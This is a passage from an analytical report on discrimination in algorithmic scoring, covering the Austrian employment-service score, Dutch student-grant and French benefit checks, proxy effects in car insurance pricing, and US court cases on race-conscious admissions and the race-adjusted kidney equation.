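The finding is weaker than the percentages suggest. Achterhold and colleagues tested the model on about 200 people, 30% of the sample. Their figures imply that the model put only about 20 of them in the high group and was wrong about half of those, so the gap between women and men is based on roughly ten cases. They also had to use having a child as a proxy for care duties, and some of the job seekers may have found work because advisers helped them. The study shows that the model could fail young women in this way, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often.

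It also tested repairs. The most effective one adjusted the model's decisions separately for men and women until the error rates were similar. This cut the gap in wrongful high placements from 19 points to 4, and accuracy fell only from 67% to 64%. Such a repair requires data on each person's sex, so it replaces one direct use of sex with another.

### The ban and the court rulings

The data protection authority opened its own inquiry in March 2020. On 16 August it banned the system from 1 January 2021 unless a suitable legal basis existed by then. The agency had planned to make the system compulsory for advisers nationwide on that day. According to Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), a judgment of Austria's highest administrative court, the authority held that the score created new information about each person and that no law specifically allowed a public body to do this. It also held that the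 system breached Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Advisers formally made the final decision, but the authority thought some might simply adopt the score.

The agency appealed, and in December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court ruled in its favor, finding that existing employment law was a sufficient basis and that advisers made the decisions. Three years later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court annulled that judgment and sent the case back. The same month, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that a score can itself count as an automated decision if it plays a decisive part in what happens next. The main question in the Austrian dispute then became how much the advisers really decided.

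On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the agency again. The trade news site PPC Land reports that the court relied on several safeguards:

- advisers had to interview each job seeker before assessing them;
- their training covered factors the score left out, such as debt, housing and motivation;
- the computer could not overwrite an adviser's correction;
- offices tracked how often advisers changed the score.

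The court called the advisers' role "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature". But the compulsory system never ran, so nobody could observe how often busy advisers would have departed from the score.

The ruling does not appear to have decided anything about discrimination. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) describes a decision about human oversight and data processing. PPC Land reports that the court rejected an argument about bias, but the argument was that advisers would unconsciously rely on the score. The ban had not been based on unequal treatment of women or foreigners, and in 2020 the court had held that it could review only the ground on which the authority had acted. No judge in this case therefore seems to have answered the question that caused the outcry, whether an employment service may lower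 a person's score for being a woman.

Eurofound notes that the authority could still attempt an extraordinary appeal, and that the decision supports continued use of the tool. But VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the agency had deleted the tool and everything else connected with the project in autumn 2020, because the ban also covered storing the data. The deleted work was worth about €2.5 million. Kopf said the agency would not revive the tool, and that today one would probably use AI instead.

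The deletion also means that outsiders can study the Austrian score only by rebuilding it from the published fragments, as Eppel and colleagues and Achterhold and colleagues both had to do. American hospitals, by contrast, could recalculate old kidney results because the formula and the blood tests survived.

### Dutch student grants

The Dutch education agency, DUO, pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used a risk score to help choose which of them to check for falsely claiming to have left home. The score used three inputs and was higher for vocational students, younger students and those whose address was close to their parents'. Staff then chose students for home visits, and those who failed the check had to repay money and often pay a fine.

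All three inputs can correlate with ethnic origin, though none looks like a measure of it. Students from migrant families, for example, are more likely to take vocational courses. In June 2023 the investigative platform Investico and its media partners reported that nearly all the accused students in cases they had gathered from lawyers had a migration background. DUO stopped using the score, and the education minister commissioned a review from the consultancy PwC.

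The review concluded in March 2024 that the checks had discriminated indirectly, and the minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, apologised. That November the government announced it would return about €61 million to more than 10,000 students. The evidence came from looking at whom the agency had accused, and a paired test on origin would have found nothing.

### French family benefits

France's family benefits fund, the CNAF, pays housing, family and minimum-income benefits to millions of households. It scores each household on how likely it is to have been overpaid, and uses the scores to choose whom to inspect. In November 2023 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net published the source code of two older versions, obtained through requests for official documents. The fund withheld the version then in use, arguing that disclosure would help people cheat.

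The code had no input for nationality or origin. The factors that raised a household's score included a low income, unemployment, receiving the minimum-income benefit, spending much of its income on rent, and receiving the disabled adults' allowance while working. Critics argued that the fund was directing its inspections at the poor. The fund replied that the score was meant to detect errors, not fraud, and that these households' benefits are recalculated often, which makes mistakes more likely. Both claims can be true, because even a score that predicts overpayment accurately will lead to more inspections of poor households, whose benefits have the most complicated rules.

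In October 2024 fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International France, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring. They relied on data protection and discrimination law, so their case could produce a ruling on discrimination, which the Austrian case did not. The fund defended the score, and the case was still open a year later.

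### Correction, abandonment and defence

| | Austria | Netherlands | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin or nationality an input | Yes, as citizenship | No | No |
| What became public | Weights of a simplified formula | Who had faced accusations | Code of older versions |
| Who forced the issue | Data protection authority | Journalists, then the minister | Campaigners, through the courts |
| Result | Agency abandoned the score | Apology and repayment | Fund defended the score |

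Austria used sensitive attributes most visibly, but its agency never conceded that the weights were wrong. The agency gave up the score because a regulator objected to the legal basis for processing the data, an objection that could equally have stopped a formula that didn't include sex. The Dutch government was the only one to accept that a score had discriminated, even though the Dutch formula looked the most neutral.

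The kind of harm explains part of the difference. The Dutch agency had accused identifiable students and taken their money, so the government could count them and pay them back. In April 2019 the Austrian agency wrote that it had not yet treated anyone on the basis of the score. When the French fund inspects a household and finds no error, the household has lost time and privacy, which are harder to compensate than money.

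Politics probably mattered as well. In January 2021 the Dutch cabinet had resigned over a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents, many with a migration background, of childcare benefit fraud. A minister who heard in 2023 that another agency might have done something similar had good reason to order a review quickly.

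## How other variables take over when an attribute is removed

Austria's employment service deleted its whole score, so nobody found out what would have happened if it had removed only the weight for being a woman. Car insurance is a better test. Insurers used to charge young men more than young women because young men have more accidents and worse ones. Regulators in the European Union and California told insurers to stop using sex in their prices but let them keep most of their other inputs. Those inputs then took over part of the influence sex had on prices, for largely arithmetic reasons.

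### Where the extra weight comes from

Suppose the yearly cost of insuring a driver is

cost = a + b × male + c × X

Here "male" is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and X is a permitted input, for example 1 for a powerful car and 0 for any other. An insurer that records both can estimate the weights from past claims. The weight b is how much more a man costs the insurer than a woman with the same kind of car, and c is how much more a powerful car costs the insurer than any other car with a driver of the same sex.

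Now the insurer deletes the column for sex and fits the formula again. The car still gives a hint about the driver's sex, and a second equation describes the hint:

male = m + d × X + remainder

The number d is the slope from regressing male on X, which means finding the line that best predicts one from the other. For a yes-or-no input, d is the share of men among drivers of powerful cars minus the share of men among all other drivers. Putting the second equation into the first gives

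cost = (a + b × m) + (c + b × d) × X + b × remainder

A program that predicts cost from the car alone gives the car a weight of c + b × d, where c is the car's weight when sex is also included, b is the effect of sex on cost, and d is how strongly the car predicts sex. The part of sex that the car cannot predict is uncorrelated with the car, so it does not change this weight. The added b × d is the proxy effect, which disappears only if sex makes no difference to cost (b = 0) or the car does not predict sex (d = 0). With several permitted inputs, each has its own d, measured with the others held fixed.

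Suppose an insurer covers 100 men and 100 women. Each driver costs it €300, plus €200 if male and €50 if the car is powerful, and 60 of the men and 20 of the women have powerful cars. The average man costs €530 and the average woman €310, a gap of €220. Men make up 75% of the 80 drivers with powerful cars and a third of the other 120, a difference of about 0.42. When the insurer drops sex from the model, the weight on the car therefore rises by about 0.42 × €200, from €50 to about €133. Because the share of men with powerful cars is 40 percentage points higher than the share of women, men pay about €53 more on average.

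| Driver | Price with sex included | Price with sex dropped | Price with sex averaged out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, powerful car | €550 | €500 | €450 |
| Man, other car | €500 | €367 | €400 |
| Woman, powerful car | €350 | €500 | €450 |
| Woman, other car | €300 | €367 | €400 |
| **Average gap between men and women** | **€220** | **€53** | **€20** |

Removing sex from the model closes most of the price gap, but €33 of the remaining €53 does not reflect the cost of insuring cars. The woman with a powerful car does worst, as her price rises from €350 to €500, partly because most people who drive cars like hers are men.

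That €33 is a sixth of the €200 that the insurer used to charge men directly. In a formula of this kind, the fraction always equals the share of the variation in sex that the remaining inputs can predict. With one input, that share is the square of the input's correlation with sex (here 0.41², or about a sixth). One modest proxy therefore restores little of the old difference, but many inputs that together identified nearly everyone's sex would restore nearly all of it, even if each looked harmless.

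### Averaging the attribute out

The last column of the table follows a method from *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011). The insurer first estimates the formula with sex included, so that a powerful car adds only its own €50. It then prices every driver as if they had the average value for sex. Half the drivers are men, so everyone pays half of the €200, and the price is €400 plus €50 for a powerful car. The remaining gap of €20 exists because more men than women drive powerful cars, which cost more to insure.

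Banning the car as an input too would close the gap, and everyone would pay €420, but the insurer could no longer use a factor that affects claims. Pope and Sydnor designed their method to remove proxy effects without that loss of accuracy, and illustrated it with data from an American system that scores unemployed people to decide who needs help finding work.

Averaging out sex is still slightly less accurate than dropping it, because a proxy effect contains real information about cost. In the example, the typical error is €100 with sex averaged out and €91 with sex dropped. With sex averaged out, drivers of powerful cars pay €450 but cost €500 on average, while other drivers pay €400 and cost €367. A rival that dropped sex could offer the second group €367, leaving the first insurer with the drivers it loses money on. An insurer would therefore find it hard to adopt the method alone, and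 a regulator who wanted it used would have to require it of every insurer.

The larger obstacle is that the first step requires knowing each customer's sex. Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014), in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, call this ironic, because lawmakers would have to make sure that insurers kept collecting information they may not use. A ban on using sex discourages insurers from recording it. An insurer with no record of sex can't misuse it, but neither the insurer nor anyone who audits its data can measure b or d.

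Zhang, Liu and Shi (2025), in *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, propose working from deliberately scrambled records. In a simple illustration of the general idea, each customer's recorded sex has a known 25% chance of being wrong. Nobody can rely on a single record, but the insurer can still compare groups. If the true gap in average cost between men and women were €220, the gap between people recorded as men and people recorded as women would be €110. Because the insurer knows the error rate, it could double the recorded gap to recover the true one.

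The same arithmetic applies to race. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, studied the tools that help New York City judges decide whom to hold before trial. All the commonly used tools leave race out, but nearly all had substantial proxy effects that worked against Black defendants. Removing every input correlated with race wouldn't have been practical, because nearly all the inputs are correlated with it. They tested two remedies, one that averages race out and another that learns the weights from white defendants alone and applies them to everybody. Both substantially reduced the number of Black defendants who would have been detained if judges had followed the tools. Both also need data on race, so a court might object to using race in the estimation even if it had no effect on any individual's score.

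### Europe after the Test-Achats ruling

A 2004 EU directive banned sex-based insurance prices but let member states make exceptions where accurate statistics supported them. The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats challenged the clause allowing exceptions, and in March 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled it invalid. Insurers had until 21 December 2012 to comply.

The European Commission's guidelines still allowed inputs correlated with sex if they were true risk factors in their own right. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing*, a 2026 paper, explains that an insurer may not use an input that is correlated with sex but has no effect on claims. This rule would exclude the loan example's clothing-chain loyalty card but allow the powerful car. It doesn't limit how heavily an allowed input may count, so an insurer could justify including the car by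 its own €50 effect and then charge €133 for it. Aseervatham and colleagues point out that the guidelines set no quantitative method.

Such prices are often defended on the grounds that men and women with identical cars pay the same, but this shows only that the insurer doesn't use sex directly. The British Financial Services Consumer Panel (2023) noted that people might consider it fair for men to pay more because they tend to drive cars with larger engines, since a woman with the same engine would probably pay the same. In the example she does pay the same, €500, but €83 of the weight on her car is there because drivers of such cars are more often men.

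Aseervatham and colleagues estimated how much this matters in practice using about 36,000 liability contracts from one German insurer in 2011, the year before the ban took effect. The data contained too few accidents to rebuild the insurer's pricing formula from claims, so they inferred it from the prices customers paid. They then compared the full formula, the formula without sex, and Pope and Sydnor's method.

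Women aged 21 to 25 paid about €129 a year less than comparable men. Men and women aged 26 to 65 paid roughly the same, and after that women paid more, by about €37 at ages 71 to 75. Dropping sex from the formula hardly affected how well it matched actual prices, but in the simplest version it raised the weight on engine power by 4%, from 29.4 to 30.6 cents per kilowatt.

For most drivers, dropping sex gave nearly the same prices as averaging it out. The two methods differed for young and old drivers, and most for young women, who would keep part of their old discount through the proxies. Aseervatham and colleagues suggest that proxy effects were weak because sex was only weakly correlated with the other inputs. Another possible reason, for middle-aged drivers, is that men and women of that age already paid about the same, so b in the formula was close to zero and there was little for another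 input to take over.

Among drivers aged 21 to 25, the correlation between sex and engine power was 0.31, the highest in the data. By the squaring rule, engine power alone would restore about 9% of the direct difference, or about €12 a year. When the researchers simulated higher correlations, about 30% of the direct difference remained at a correlation of 0.6, close to the 36% expected under the rule.

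These forecasts assume that an insurer simply refits its formula. Insurers could also strengthen the effect. Aseervatham and colleagues show that one easy way is to let engine power count differently at different ages, which gives the formula more combinations of variables that can stand in for a driver's sex.

There is less evidence on real prices after the ban. *Observing and Recommending from a Social Web with Biases* (2016) summarises work that the economist Stephen McDonald presented to the Royal Economic Society in 2015. He found that British men under 50 still appeared to pay more than women, and linked this to insurers' use of job titles. Civil engineers, who are mostly men, paid 13% above the average premium, and dental nurses, who are mostly women, paid 10% below it.

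Those two figures are consistent with a proxy effect but don't establish one. Civil engineers may drive further or to more dangerous places, and insurers may have charged them more before the ban. Stronger evidence would be a change at the end of 2012 in what drivers in male-dominated jobs paid relative to otherwise similar drivers in female-dominated jobs.

A paired test would not settle the matter either because, as with the loyalty-card score, it can catch direct use of sex but not a heavier weight on a car or job that both drivers share. *Testing software for non-discrimination* (2025), an audit of Italian car insurance, ran such tests on sex and other attributes, comparing both the cheapest quote and the average of the five cheapest.

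### What California's insurers filed

On 1 January 2019 California's insurance commissioner banned the use of sex in pricing car insurance. *Gendered Market Devices* (2024) links the rule to a new state law that let residents register their gender as non-binary, and notes that only a handful of other states have such a ban. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog welcomed the ban as an application of Proposition 103, a voter-approved measure that bases premiums mainly on driving record and experience.

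The next commissioner, Ricardo Lara, promised to watch insurers closely. According to Route Fifty's *California Now Prohibits Use of Gender in Determining Auto Insurance Rates* (2019), he expected the changes to be "revenue neutral", so no company would make more money from them. Revenue neutrality offers little protection against proxies. All three pricing methods in the worked example raise the same total, an average of €420 per driver, and differ only in how much each driver pays.

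Demirci's preliminary draft *Gender-Neutral Pricing and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) examines both the prices people paid and the formulas used to set them. The prices came from a national survey of household spending. Before the ban, Californian men under 25 paid roughly 14% more than women of the same age, while older men and women paid about the same.

To measure the effect of the ban, Demirci compared the change in the gap among young Californians with the change among older Californians, and also compared young Californians with young people in states that still allowed sex as an input.

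| Comparison | Fall in the gap, simple estimate | Fall in the gap, allowing for age, car and other differences |
|---|---|---|
| Older drivers in California | 4.8 points | 6.2 points |
| Young drivers in other states | 1.1 points (could be chance) | 4.1 points |

The draft's introduction also gives 8 points for the first comparison, which doesn't match its results. On the adjusted estimates, the ban removed between a quarter and a half of the gap. Even that range overstates the precision of the data, since the margin of error around the 6.2-point estimate runs from about 1 point to 11. Young men's premiums fell and young women's rose, as expected when a formula stops distinguishing between them.

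To find out why a gap remained, Demirci collected several car insurers' filings for 2015 to 2020. Most American states require car insurers to submit the inputs they use, the multiplier for each category and the rule that combines them into a price. A national database holds these filings, which can run to thousands of pages.

Demirci then looked for permitted inputs that pointed to young men. Using a national travel survey that records both people and their vehicles, Demirci fitted four kinds of statistical model to predict who was a man under 25. Pickup trucks such as the Ford F-series and the Ram stood out as predictors. Demirci grouped these vehicles as "young male cars" and compared them with vehicles that young men were no more likely to drive than anyone else.

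Insurers' multipliers treated cars associated with young men as about 7% riskier than neutral cars before the ban and about 14% riskier afterwards. Household spending on insurance moved in the same direction. Pickup owners' premiums rose by about 9% after the ban, whatever the owner's age or sex, while owners of neutral cars saw no significant change. Single people saw no significant change either, although they also tend to be young, so insurers seem to have put the extra weight on the type of vehicle rather than on marital status.

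The pattern matches the prediction from c + b × d, but there are other possible explanations. Pickups may have become more expensive to repair, or their drivers may have had more accidents in those years, and the second of the two years after the ban was the first year of the pandemic. The spending results for pickups come only from California, so comparing the same insurers' multipliers for the same trucks in states without a ban would show whether the increase was specific to California.

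A later version of the study, *Can Gender-Blind Algorithmic Pricing Eliminate the Gender Gap?*, won a prize from the CESifo research network. The University of Warwick's announcement, *Ozge Demirci wins the CESifo Distinguished Affiliate Award*, reports the same finding, that insurers charged significantly more for features associated with young men after the ban. The direction of the result is therefore better supported than any single figure in the draft.

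Demirci could see this shift in the weights only because state law made insurers file their multipliers for price regulation, which allowed a comparison from year to year. Premiums alone would have shown pickup owners paying more, but not whether the insurers had changed the multiplier for pickups or something else in the formula. The German researchers had to infer one insurer's formula from its customers' bills. Publishing the formula evidently didn't deter insurers from making the substitution.

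### Ethnicity and postcodes

Proxy effects are harder to measure for ethnicity, because insurers usually don't record it. Researchers in Britain have mostly used neighbourhood data. Citizens Advice's *What to do about discriminatory pricing* compared the car insurance spending of the charity's debt clients across 18,000 postcodes in England and Wales. It found that people of colour paid more and argued that this might be indirect discrimination. Debt clients are not typical drivers, and a difference in price alone does not show whether their risk differed.

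Burning Cost (2026), a blog on insurance pricing, reports that in 2025 Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, found a yearly gap of £307 in motor premiums between postcodes with many minority residents and mostly white ones, and that £28 of it remained after adjustment for risk. The exact amounts are uncertain because they come from a second-hand summary. If they are right, differences in measured risk account for most of the gap, but the remaining £28 could still contain a proxy effect. The risk adjustment could contain one too, since an adjustment that uses weights inflated by b × d would count part of the proxy effect as risk.

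*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) tries to measure the effect more directly. It estimates the weights without the sensitive attribute, then adds the attribute back and checks how much those weights change. The change is the b × d in the derivation. The study applied this test and a simpler one to public quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois. In the simpler test, every insurer charged more in minority zip codes than in white zip codes of comparable risk, by $34 to $158 a year.

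The result of the proxy test depended on which formula was used to decide whether a change in weights was more than chance. With the standard formula, none of the 34 insurers showed a statistically significant change. With a corrected formula, all of them did, and at 16 the change was also large enough to count as a problem under the study's threshold. The researchers offer these results as an illustration of the method because the data described zip codes and they had to estimate the racial make-up. A regulator who adopted such a test would have to specify the formula and the threshold, because otherwise an insurer could choose the version it passed.

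*New research could deliver fairer insurance deals for customers*, from City St George's, describes a study of a real motor pricing model in which proxy effects could be minor across all customers but significant for particular groups. Young drivers from one ethnic group received systematically higher quotes, partly because of proxies. In the German result, the effect was also small overall but concentrated among the young.

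The same study found that some inputs reduce proxy discrimination. An input can do this by measuring what the attribute was standing in for. If men cost more partly because they drive further, adding an accurate record of mileage makes b smaller, so the car variable takes over less when sex is removed. Kidney specialists hoped cystatin C would do something similar.

### When employers may not ask

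Bans on questions in hiring can lead employers to use race as a proxy for the information they can no longer request. Many American jurisdictions have adopted "ban the box" rules, named after the box applicants tick on a form, which stop employers from asking about criminal records until late in the hiring process. The rules aim to help people with records, who are disproportionately Black men.

Suppose 30 of 100 Black applicants and 10 of 100 white applicants have a criminal record, and an employer wants to avoid hiring anyone who does. If the application form includes a question about records, the employer turns away those 40 people and has no record-based reason to distinguish among the other 160. Without the question, an employer willing to guess by race treats every Black applicant as three times as likely as a white applicant to have a record. The 70 Black applicants without a record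 can then no longer show this early in the process. In the derivation's terms, the record is the missing variable and race is the input that gains weight.

Demirci's review cites two studies of "ban the box" rules, which restrict when employers can ask about criminal records. Agan and Starr (2018), a field experiment, and Doleac and Hansen (2020), a study of employment, found that Black men became less likely to get an interview or a job under these rules. Bartik and Nelson (2016) studied a related ban on checking applicants' credit histories and found that it significantly reduced the rate at which Black job seekers found work.

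An insurer may use engine size in place of a removed attribute, but an American employer who marks down Black applicants because of what race suggests about their records is committing disparate treatment. The employer's reasoning is usually unwritten, so researchers have no model weights or filings to examine and have had to detect the shift from who gets called back and who gets hired.

California's rule moved prices for young men and women closer together, and proxies undid only part of that change. But the hiring bans hurt many of the people they were meant to help, because the rules hid information that had protected applicants with clean records. Before removing an input, it is therefore worth asking who benefits from it and what decision-makers will guess without it.

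### Substitution without intent

Pickup trucks can replace sex in an insurer's model without anyone choosing them for that purpose. An analyst who deletes the sex column and refits the model will produce the full proxy effect and may never notice it. Demirci writes that insurers began to use other features to compensate for the missing information, which suggests a decision, but automatic refitting would have changed the filings in the same way.

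Tschantz distinguishes definitions of proxy discrimination based on statistical association, causation and intention. The California evidence supports a finding of proxy discrimination under the first definition and, less firmly, under the second. It provides little information about intention.

The size of the change is one clue to whether the refit alone caused it. A regulator with the insurer's claims data, including sex, could repeat the refit to see what weight it gives. In the worked example, the refit alone would lead the insurer to charge €133 for a powerful car. If the insurer charges €180, either its costs have changed or somebody has raised the weight.

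An input that first appears just after a ban also deserves a closer look, because refitting changes the weights of existing inputs but doesn't add any. The test is whether the new input predicts claims among women alone and among men alone. A powerful car does, since it adds €50 for either sex, but the loyalty card doesn't. New combinations of existing inputs, such as age with engine power, are harder to judge, because they can improve a forecast for good reasons and still reveal more about the driver's sex.

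Internal records are the best evidence of intent. They might show that staff measured how well the permitted inputs predicted sex, or rejected a version of the formula because it narrowed the gap too much. Such documents seldom become public without a lawsuit or a leak. In the football case, journalists uncovered emails.

An insurer's intentions can also change while its formula stays the same. An insurer that refitted its prices in 2019 without thinking about proxies may not have intended to use them. If it then reads Demirci's study, finds the same effect in its own weights and keeps it because the prices are profitable, the effect is no longer accidental.

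## How visible use of race or sex fares in court

In many American discrimination claims, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant treated people differently on purpose. The plaintiff can show this by pointing to a term for race or sex in the defendant's formula, but if the formula uses a proxy, they need figures on how each group fared, evidence of what the designers intended, or both. For example, an insurer whose refitted formula charges pickup owners more may never have meant to charge young men more.

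### What a written term proves

The Los Angeles water and power department made its female employees pay 14.84% more into the pension fund than men on the same salary. Women live longer on average, so their pensions did cost more. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978) the U.S. Supreme Court still held that the department had broken Title VII, the federal law against discrimination in employment. The court reasoned that Title VII protects individuals, and that even a woman who would die young paid the higher rate. The difference in contribution rates was enough to prove discrimination, so the employees didn't have to prove that the department disliked women.

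A year later the court considered a Massachusetts rule that gave military veterans absolute priority for civil service jobs. The rule never mentioned sex, but more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney, who had scored well on the exams and kept losing jobs to veterans with lower scores, argued that the rule discriminated against women. The court ruled against her, holding that a challenger must show that lawmakers chose a rule "because of," not merely "in spite of," its effect on a group.

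Someone who can't prove intent may be able to claim disparate impact instead, but some laws don't let private plaintiffs do this. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans race discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, including those at most universities and hospitals. Since a 2001 Supreme Court ruling, private plaintiffs can use it only against intentional discrimination.

A court can still uphold a model that has an explicit term for race or sex. The term spares the plaintiff from having to prove different treatment, so the argument moves to whether the model's owner can justify it. When a government body classifies people by race, judges ask whether it has a compelling reason and whether the classification is narrowly tailored to that reason. The test for sex is less strict, and in Loomis, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the use of sex in a recidivism score.

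### Two admissions systems at one university

On 23 June 2003 the Supreme Court ruled on two University of Michigan admissions systems that aimed to admit more students from underrepresented minorities. The undergraduate college scored applicants on a 150-point scale and generally admitted those with 100 points or more. The opinions in *Gratz v. Bollinger* list how many points the college gave for some facts about an applicant.

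| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Member of an underrepresented racial or ethnic minority | 20 |
| Perfect score on the SAT admission test | 12 |
| Lives in Michigan | 10 |
| Child of a graduate | 4 |
| Outstanding essay | 3 |

An applicant with 85 points would usually have to wait for a decision, but the 20 points added for race brought the total to 105, which was enough for admission. The court struck down the system by six votes to three because the bonus was automatic and decided the outcome for nearly every minimally qualified minority applicant.

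The law school did not use a points system. Its staff read each file and considered race among many other things, aiming to enroll a "critical mass" of minority students. The court upheld this by five votes to four in *Grutter v. Bollinger*, although the weight given to race was large. In 2000 the law school admitted 35% of its underrepresented minority applicants, and the university's own expert calculated that it would have admitted 10% without considering race.

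The majority's distinction has some substance, because a reader with the whole file can give an applicant's race little weight in one case and a lot in another, while a fixed bonus is always the same. But an outsider can't check whether the readers did this. Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, pointed out that Black applicants made up 9.7% of the applicant pool and 9.4% of those admitted in 1995, and 7.5% and 7.3% in 2000. He thought such close tracking looked more like a quota than a reading of individual files.

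Seven of the nine justices voted for the same side in both cases, so the different results depended on O'Connor and Breyer. Justice Souter wrote in his *Gratz* dissent that equal protection should not reward those who "hide the ball". Justice Ginsburg preferred Michigan's disclosed system to reaching similar numbers through "winks, nods, and disguises". Within months the college replaced its point system with individual review and more essay questions.

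### The Harvard ruling and the fight over proxies

Harvard had no fixed bonus for race either, but it acknowledged that race could tip a decision. Students for Fair Admissions, a group opposed to racial preferences, sued in 2014 and obtained years of admissions records through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. According to figures the Supreme Court cited, a Black applicant in the fourth-lowest tenth academically had a 12.8% chance of admission, and an Asian American in the top tenth had a 12.7% chance. The trial judge found no intentional discrimination against Asian Americans. In June 2023 the Supreme Court still ruled against Harvard, because the university could not justify its openly defended use of race.

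The court also objected to the vagueness that had helped the law school in 2003. Fagan stresses that the justices wanted goals a court can measure, and that there is no agreed way to measure aims such as training future leaders. A university may still consider an applicant's account of how race affected their life, for example as evidence of courage. But the court warned that what "cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly".

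That warning is hard to enforce when the criteria look neutral. In 2020 Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Virginia, dropped its entrance exam and reserved places for the top students of each middle school. The school board openly discussed racial diversity while it designed the rules, and Asian Americans' share of offers fell from 73% to 54%. A federal appeals court still upheld the rules in 2023, partly because Asian Americans received a larger share of offers than of applications. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024.

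Statistics can be enough to get a settlement. George Stewart, a rejected applicant, had no written race rule to cite when he sued six Texas medical schools. The Texas Tribune's *In lawsuit settlement, Texas Tech’s med school promises it won’t consider race* (2025) reports that he had obtained admission test data, which he said showed that Texas Tech accepted Black and Hispanic students with much lower scores than white and Asian students. Texas Tech denied wrongdoing but promised not to consider race, and Stewart dropped his claims and agreed not to reapply.

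The University of Texas at Austin made a change that outsiders can check more easily. Bloomberg Law's *University of Texas Resolves Race Admissions Case with Students* (2026) reports that nobody in its admissions office will see the race boxes that applicants tick. Students for Fair Admissions then agreed to dismiss its case. Hiding the boxes prevents staff from using them, though an essay or a list of activities can still reveal an applicant's race.

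In July 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi issued guidance on proxies for organisations that receive federal money. Under the guidance, a neutral criterion is unlawful if an organisation chooses it because it correlates with race or sex, or uses it to favour or disfavour a group. Her examples include requiring "lived experience" or "cultural competence", recruiting from areas chosen for their racial make-up, and asking for diversity statements. The principle applies whichever group benefits, but most of the examples are practices of diversity programmes. The guidance is not binding law. It sets no statistical threshold, so its application depends on what investigators conclude about motive.

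Fagan proposes a test that doesn't depend on motive. If two models predict equally well, the law should prefer the one whose inputs are weaker proxies for race. To settle disputes, each side would build a model and run it on data that neither had seen. When one model predicts slightly better, lawmakers could cap how strongly its inputs may act as proxies for race.

One version of the cap would pass a perfect proxy for race. It adds race to a model and measures how much more of the outcome the model then explains, counting a smaller gain as less proxy power. Fagan himself describes a bank that predicts default from a change of surname and the number of joint accounts, which matter only as signs of divorce. Adding marital status to the bank's model would explain nothing more, because those two inputs already carry all its information. One could catch the substitution by checking whether the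 weights on the two inputs fall sharply when marital status is added, as the study of Illinois car insurers did with zip codes.

### Patients sue over the kidney equation

Nobody disputes that laboratories applied the race multiplier in the kidney equation only to Black patients, but patients who sued over it still had to show who was responsible for it. *Patients Sue UNOS, Hospitals Over Race-Based Calculation for Transplant Eligibility* (Robinson, 2024), citing Reuters, reports that by October 2024 patients had filed at least ten suits against UNOS, the nonprofit that ran the transplant list. Researchers had written the equation, laboratories had calculated the results, and hospitals had submitted them.

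Anthony Randall, a patient at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, had waited more than five years for a kidney when he sued UNOS and the hospital in April 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Racial Discrimination in Organ Transplants Alleged in Lawsuit* (2023) reports his claim that the formula was biased against him and thousands of other Black patients. According to the legal research service Midpage (2024), a federal judge let the discrimination claims continue in March 2024. Randall could no longer seek an order changing the defendants' conduct, however, because he had since received a transplant.

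Randall wants to represent other affected patients in a class action, a single lawsuit on behalf of many people. The Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026) reports that the judge took the request under consideration in February 2026. Class status matters because a patient with kidney failure may not be able to pursue a case alone for years.

Dexter Welch's case is an example of individual proof. In September 2011 a blood test gave him an eGFR of 23 with the race multiplier and 19 without it. He started dialysis on 24 April 2018, and the transplant list counted his waiting time from that day. Vanderbilt University Medical Center found the old test in late 2023, and UNOS moved his start date back by 2,417 days, the time between the test and his first dialysis. At one point per 365 days, that added 6.62 points to his score. But Vanderbilt had made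 him inactive on the list in October 2022 because of his poor health, so he could not receive a kidney. He sued in April 2024.

In the February 2025 ruling, published as FindLaw's *Welch v. United Network for Organ Sharing*, Welch lost his Title VI claim against UNOS for a reason unrelated to the equation. Title VI applies only to organisations that receive federal "financial assistance", and the judge found that the government pays UNOS for a service. Midpage (2025) reports that Welch's state-law discrimination claim against UNOS survived, as did his federal and state discrimination claims against Vanderbilt. His claim that Vanderbilt breached a duty of trust by not telling him about the multiplier failed because he lacked admissible evidence about particular staff.

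Welch also asked the judge to find the defendants liable without a trial, and the judge refused. Vanderbilt argued that it had followed an accepted medical standard in good faith. UNOS argued that its written policy contained no race rule. The policy set a cut-off of 20 for "measured or estimated" kidney function without naming an equation. Welch replied that the defendants had used the multiplier knowingly, despite criticism in medical journals since 2011. The judge found that the factual dispute over intent required a trial. A visible race term therefore wasn't enough to establish intent without a trial, at least where the defendant had borrowed it from medicine.

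Cleveland Holt, a Black veteran from Georgia, learned that he should have been on the waitlist in 2016, not 2019, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. In February 2026 a federal judge let his Title VI claim against UNOS proceed (Caulder, 2026, *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit*). This decision may not conflict with the Tennessee ruling, because the Tennessee judge also found Welch's allegations about federal assistance sufficient at the start and rejected the claim only after examining UNOS's contract.

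| Plaintiff | State | Title VI claim against UNOS | Most recent reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randall | California | Allowed to proceed, 2024 | Judge considering class status, February 2026 |
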